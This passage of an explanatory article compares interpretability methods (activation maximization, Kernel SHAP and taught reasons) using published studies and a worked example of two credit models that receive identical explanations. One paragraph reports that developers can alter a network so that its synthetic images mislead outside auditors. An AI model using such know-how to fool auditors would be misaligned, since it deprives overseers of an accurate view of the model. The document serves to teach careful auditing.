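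Evidence suggests that the problem also occurs in trained networks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) started from images that strongly activated class units in a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples. It found very different-looking images that activated the same unit just as strongly, and others that stayed fairly close to the starting image but silenced the unit. We can therefore infer little from one strongly activating image about how the unit responds to similar or very different images.

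The input that activates a unit most can also misrepresent when the unit is normally active. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* examined a latent in a model that generates an image over many steps. The synthetic image that activated the latent most came from one stage, but the latent was active more often at another.

If linear functions are easier to understand from their extremes, people should do better with units that are closer to linear. Geirhos and colleagues tested this using existing data on how well people did with 84 units of Inception V1. People did somewhat better with units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the search (the correlation between change in direction and performance was −0.36). A second measure of linearity was unrelated to performance, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

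### Exploring with synthetic images and confirming by other means

On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend synthetic images for exploring a network and generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They also advise outside auditors not to rely on these images, because developers can alter a network so that its synthetic images mislead while its behavior on photographs hardly changes.

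Supporters of the method could accept most of this. *Feature Visualization* warned that it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself, and proposed using it with other tools. If a unit responds to photographs of birds and its synthetic image is full of feathers, researchers can hypothesize that the unit responds to feathers, then test this on photographs with the feathers covered. An image that fails the layer check can still be useful here, because the evidence comes from the photographs.

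*Feature Accentuation* describes a network that classified a photograph of a barber shop as a truck. Altering the photograph to raise its "truck" score changed the shop's wrinkled curtain, which suggested that the network had mistaken the curtain for the side of a truck. Someone could test this hypothesis by replacing the curtain with a plain wall and running the network again. If the network still classified the photograph as a truck, the explanation would be wrong.

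Models that predict brain activity can also be checked against what scientists already know about some brain regions. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) searched for an image that maximizes the predicted response of a region known to respond to faces. The resulting image produced a predicted response about four times as strong as a portrait photograph did. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

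*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) tested such images on people. The researchers generated images for five brain regions from the average predicted responses of four people, then showed them to four others in a scanner. The images produced consistent responses across these people. This is good evidence that the images activate the intended regions. But the researchers relied on their own viewing to describe what the images showed, so the scans didn't test whether those descriptions were right.

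## Two credit models that receive the same explanations

The two credit models below, constructed as an illustration, reach their maximum output on the same input. They also receive the same attributions and the same taught reason for one applicant, but they treat another applicant differently.

The first is the three-feature credit model f = max(0, 2D + I + H − 2), where D stands for high debt, I for a recent inquiry and H for a short credit history. The second is

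g = D · I · (1 + H).

Under g, high debt and a recent inquiry are worth one point together, and a short history adds another point if both are present.

| Applicant (D, I, H) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| The other five combinations | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the bank denies anyone with a score of 1 or more. The applicant who wants an explanation has high debt, a recent inquiry and a long credit history, encoded as (1, 1, 0), so the bank denies her under either model.

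### Three matching explanations

Kernel SHAP compares her with the baseline (0, 0, 0). In both models, the score is 0 with only high debt or only the inquiry, and 1 with both, so each of these features gets 0.5. Her history is the same as the baseline's and gets 0. The attributions are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0) for both f and g.

A reader might conclude that getting rid of the inquiry would halve her score, but it would fall to 0 in both models.

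Activation maximization doesn't distinguish the models either. If each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, both models reach their maximum of 2 at (1, 1, 1). Gradient ascent that starts at (0, 0, 0) stays there in both models because the gradient is 0. In f, the inner sum at (0, 0, 0) is −2, so a small change to the features leaves the output at 0. In g, the derivative with respect to each feature is a product that includes another feature, and every feature is 0.

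Searches from random starting points behave differently on f and g. Half of the points lie where f is flat, so the search on f cannot move from them, while the search on g can move from almost anywhere. But a researcher who discards failed searches and keeps only the best input would miss this difference.

Real networks have this problem too, because many of them use the same function, ReLU, or max(0, ·). The software library `visual` has an option that lets gradients through inactive ReLUs during the first 16 steps if the gradients would otherwise all be zero. With a step size of 0.1, this would move the input out of f's flat region in four steps, but it wouldn't help with g, which multiplies its features. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (2024) changes how gradients are computed without changing the network's outputs, and reports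 higher activations for class pictures from ResNet18.

Suppose the bank also trained both models to output a reason, as in TED, and both give "high debt and a recent inquiry" for this applicant. The reason is true of both models, since her score would be 0 without either of the two.

All the explanations now agree, and none is wrong. Yet f would reject an applicant with high debt, a short history and no recent inquiry, (1, 0, 1), while g would accept them. A loan officer who reads the reason and infers that high debt is harmless without an inquiry would be right about g and wrong about f. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) cites the principle that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. The principle applies here because three attributions would have to represent eight outputs.

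### How to tell the models apart

The quickest way to tell the models apart is to run both on (1, 0, 1), but someone has to think of trying that input. Changing the first applicant's features one at a time doesn't help, because f and g agree after every such change. With three yes-or-no features, the bank can try all eight combinations, but this soon becomes impractical as features are added.

Historical data may not distinguish f and g either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* calls two models prediction-equivalent on a dataset if they give the same output for every row. If everyone in the bank's records with high debt and a short history also had a recent inquiry, f and g would be prediction-equivalent on those records, so no accuracy test using those records could tell them apart.

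Kernel SHAP does distinguish them for an applicant with all three risk factors. The attributions are (1, 0.5, 0.5) for f, as in the hand-worked example, and about (0.83, 0.83, 0.33) for g. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, write out the Shapley formula for comparing a refused applicant with a single accepted one. With three features, debt's attribution under g is

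⅓[g(1,1,1) − g(0,1,1)] + ⅙[g(1,1,0) − g(0,1,0)] + ⅙[g(1,0,1) − g(0,0,1)] + ⅓[g(1,0,0) − g(0,0,0)]

= ⅔ + ⅙ + 0 + 0 = 0.83.

For f, the third bracket is 1 instead of 0, which raises the total to 1. Kernel SHAP detects the difference because (1, 0, 1) is one of the eight inputs it evaluates. When it explained (1, 1, 0), every input it evaluated had a long history.

The same result follows from the formulas, which for yes-or-no features are f = DI + DH and g = DI + DIH. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), a Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the features in it. Debt therefore gets ½ + ½ under f, but ½ + ⅓ under g. For an applicant with a long history, H is 0 and both formulas reduce to DI.

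The attributions (1, 0.5, 0.5) identify f only if we already know that the model is either f or g. The additive model D + 0.5I + 0.5H has the same attributions at (1, 1, 1), but its score for (1, 0, 1) is 1.5. This is an example of the general limit on inferring a model's behavior from attributions.

The models also receive different attributions when we change the baseline. If the baseline is someone whose only risk factor is a short history, the attributions for the original applicant, (1, 1, 0), are (1, 0.5, −0.5) for f and about (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) for g. When only the applicant's debt is known, the program takes the other two values from the baseline and evaluates the model at (1, 0, 1).

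The choice of comparison matters in more realistic credit models too. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. Her missed payments contributed most to her worse score when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but her use of revolving credit contributed most when she was compared with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers. US guidance on credit denials describes comparisons both with people who narrowly passed and with all applicants, so a bank could give either reason without changing its model.

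### Applying Kernel SHAP to a taught reason

The methods can also be used to check one another. For example, Kernel SHAP can explain any number a model outputs, so applying it to the probability that a TED model gives to "deny, high debt" shows which features led the model to output that reason.

Kernel SHAP would expose the model that used only the postcode but output "high debt" as its reason. That model outputs "deny, high debt" for the 500 of its 1,000 applicants who live in the north. With the marginal value function and all applicants as background, a northern applicant's postcode gets +0.5 and her debt gets 0, so the bank would see that the stated reason did not depend on her debt.

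But the result of the check depends on which value function Kernel SHAP uses. Of the 500 applicants with large debts, 475 live in the north, so an applicant with a large debt has a 0.95 probability of getting this output. With the conditional value function, a northern applicant with a large debt would therefore get attributions of 0.275 for her postcode and 0.225 for her debt, which would make the reason look reasonably well founded.

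Probabilities cause another difficulty, because a class can also lose probability when another class gains it, as *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) points out. Suppose an applicant's low salary makes "deny, insufficient salary" 20 points more likely and "deny, high debt" 20 points less likely. Her salary changed only the reason for denial, but it gets −0.2 for "deny, high debt", which could look as if a low salary had helped her. Because SHAP is linear, the attributions for all the denial classes add up to those for denial itself, where her salary gets 0. The bank should therefore compute attributions for each denial class and for denial itself.

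The closest published tests use concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-labeled concepts and then use those predictions to make a decision. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) applied several attribution methods, though not Kernel SHAP, to the concepts in a bird classifier. In their examples, the output for "leg color" did not depend mainly on the leg, and the output for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. All birds of a species had the same labels, so anything that identified the species could predict leg color. The researchers also suspect that the attribution methods may not suit these models.

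Their second experiment, on knee X-rays, doesn't depend on attribution maps. They trained networks to predict arthritis severity through a single concept, such as the presence of bone spurs. Average errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept, when they trained both stages together, and between 0.59 and 0.80 when they predicted severity from the concept's true value. The concept output must therefore have contained information about severity beyond the concept it was named after. A TED network could likewise learn to encode information in a reason that its wording doesn't describe.

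More varied training data can help. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained networks to recognize playing cards in pictures of three cards. When the cards appeared in many combinations, 70 to 80% of the positive attribution for most cards fell on the correct one. But when the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, the network couldn't learn to tell them apart. Similarly, if nearly all of a bank's heavily indebted applicants live in the north, the model can't learn to use debt rather than location, even from perfectly accurate reasons.

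It also helps to look at several reasons at once. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that different concepts often had similar attribution maps, so a map that looks sensible on its own may be nearly the same as the map for an unrelated concept.

### Combining attributions with synthetic inputs

Kernel SHAP can also explain a hidden unit's activation. If f were a unit inside a larger network, activation maximization would produce a synthetic applicant with all three risk factors. For our applicant, (1, 1, 0), Kernel SHAP would attribute the unit's activation to debt and the inquiry, and none of it to a short history. A reader who saw only the synthetic applicant could conclude that a short history contributed too.

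This requires access to the network's inner layers, which Kernel SHAP doesn't normally need, and it still depends on the background data. The Captum software library's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists faster gradient-based methods for hidden units. One of them, GradientSHAP, approximates SHAP values by assuming that the features are independent and that the explanation model is linear between the baseline and the input. The unit f is not linear there. Without the random noise that GradientSHAP adds, its attributions for our applicant average (0.67, 0.33, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.5, 0), because it evaluates the unit at values such as 0.8 for debt. For g, they stay at (0.5, 0.5, 0).

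We can know what a unit detects without knowing whether it affected the decision. To find out, we can divide the output among the units instead of the input features. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet* does this for one layer of an image network, using a gradient-based method. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combines such attributions with synthetic images, so a viewer can see that the network detected a floppy ear and how much this raised the probability of "Labrador retriever".

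In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) use Shapley values to choose which units to visualize. They treat the 17,216 channels of Inception-v3 as the players and the network's accuracy as the amount to divide. To remove a channel, they replace its output with its average over a set of photographs. Removing the ten channels with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random channels made no difference.

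The researchers then made synthetic images for the most important channels. For the class "dumbbell", one channel responded to dumbbell shapes and another to people with visible arms, probably because dumbbells and arms often appear together in photographs. The Shapley values show that the second channel matters for recognizing dumbbells, which the image alone could not show. But the interpretation "people with visible arms" still comes from looking at images. Replacing many channels with their averages can also produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal use.

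### Searching for the input behind a reason

If a TED model is a neural network, activation maximization can also target one of its reasons. Hind and colleagues trained a tic-tac-toe network with one output for each pairing of a square with a reason. A search could maximize the score for "top right, Win" and show whether the resulting board has two matching marks in line with an empty top-right corner.

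This would show what the network associates with a reason in general, whereas Kernel SHAP explains one board at a time. But the search might produce an impossible board with X and O in the same square, because the network has separate inputs for each. Tic-tac-toe has so few positions that it would be easier to run the network on all of them and look at the ones that score highest.

If the postcode model were a neural network, a search for "deny, high debt" that started from a southern applicant with a small debt would change only the postcode and end with a northern applicant with the same small debt. This would show that the output depends on postcode rather than debt, despite its name. The search should maximize the score instead of the probability, as Simonyan and colleagues did for image classes.

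Hind and colleagues used a random forest for their loan data, so activation maximization wouldn't work there, but Kernel SHAP would. Both methods would work on JOEL, the fraud-detection network that Balayan and colleagues built.

The table compares the three methods when each is used alone.

| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Main assumption | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
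| Kernel SHAP | How much did each feature contribute to the gap between this prediction and the background average? | Outputs for invented inputs; background data | The background and value function suit the question | "Changing this feature would change the output by its attribution" |
| TED | Which taught reason goes with this decision? | Control over training; examples with reasons | The reasons are accurate and consistent with the decisions | "The model made the decision for this reason" |
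| Activation maximization | Which input activates this unit or class most? | Weights and gradients | The search finds a strong maximum that is relevant to ordinary inputs | "This is what the unit detects in real inputs" |
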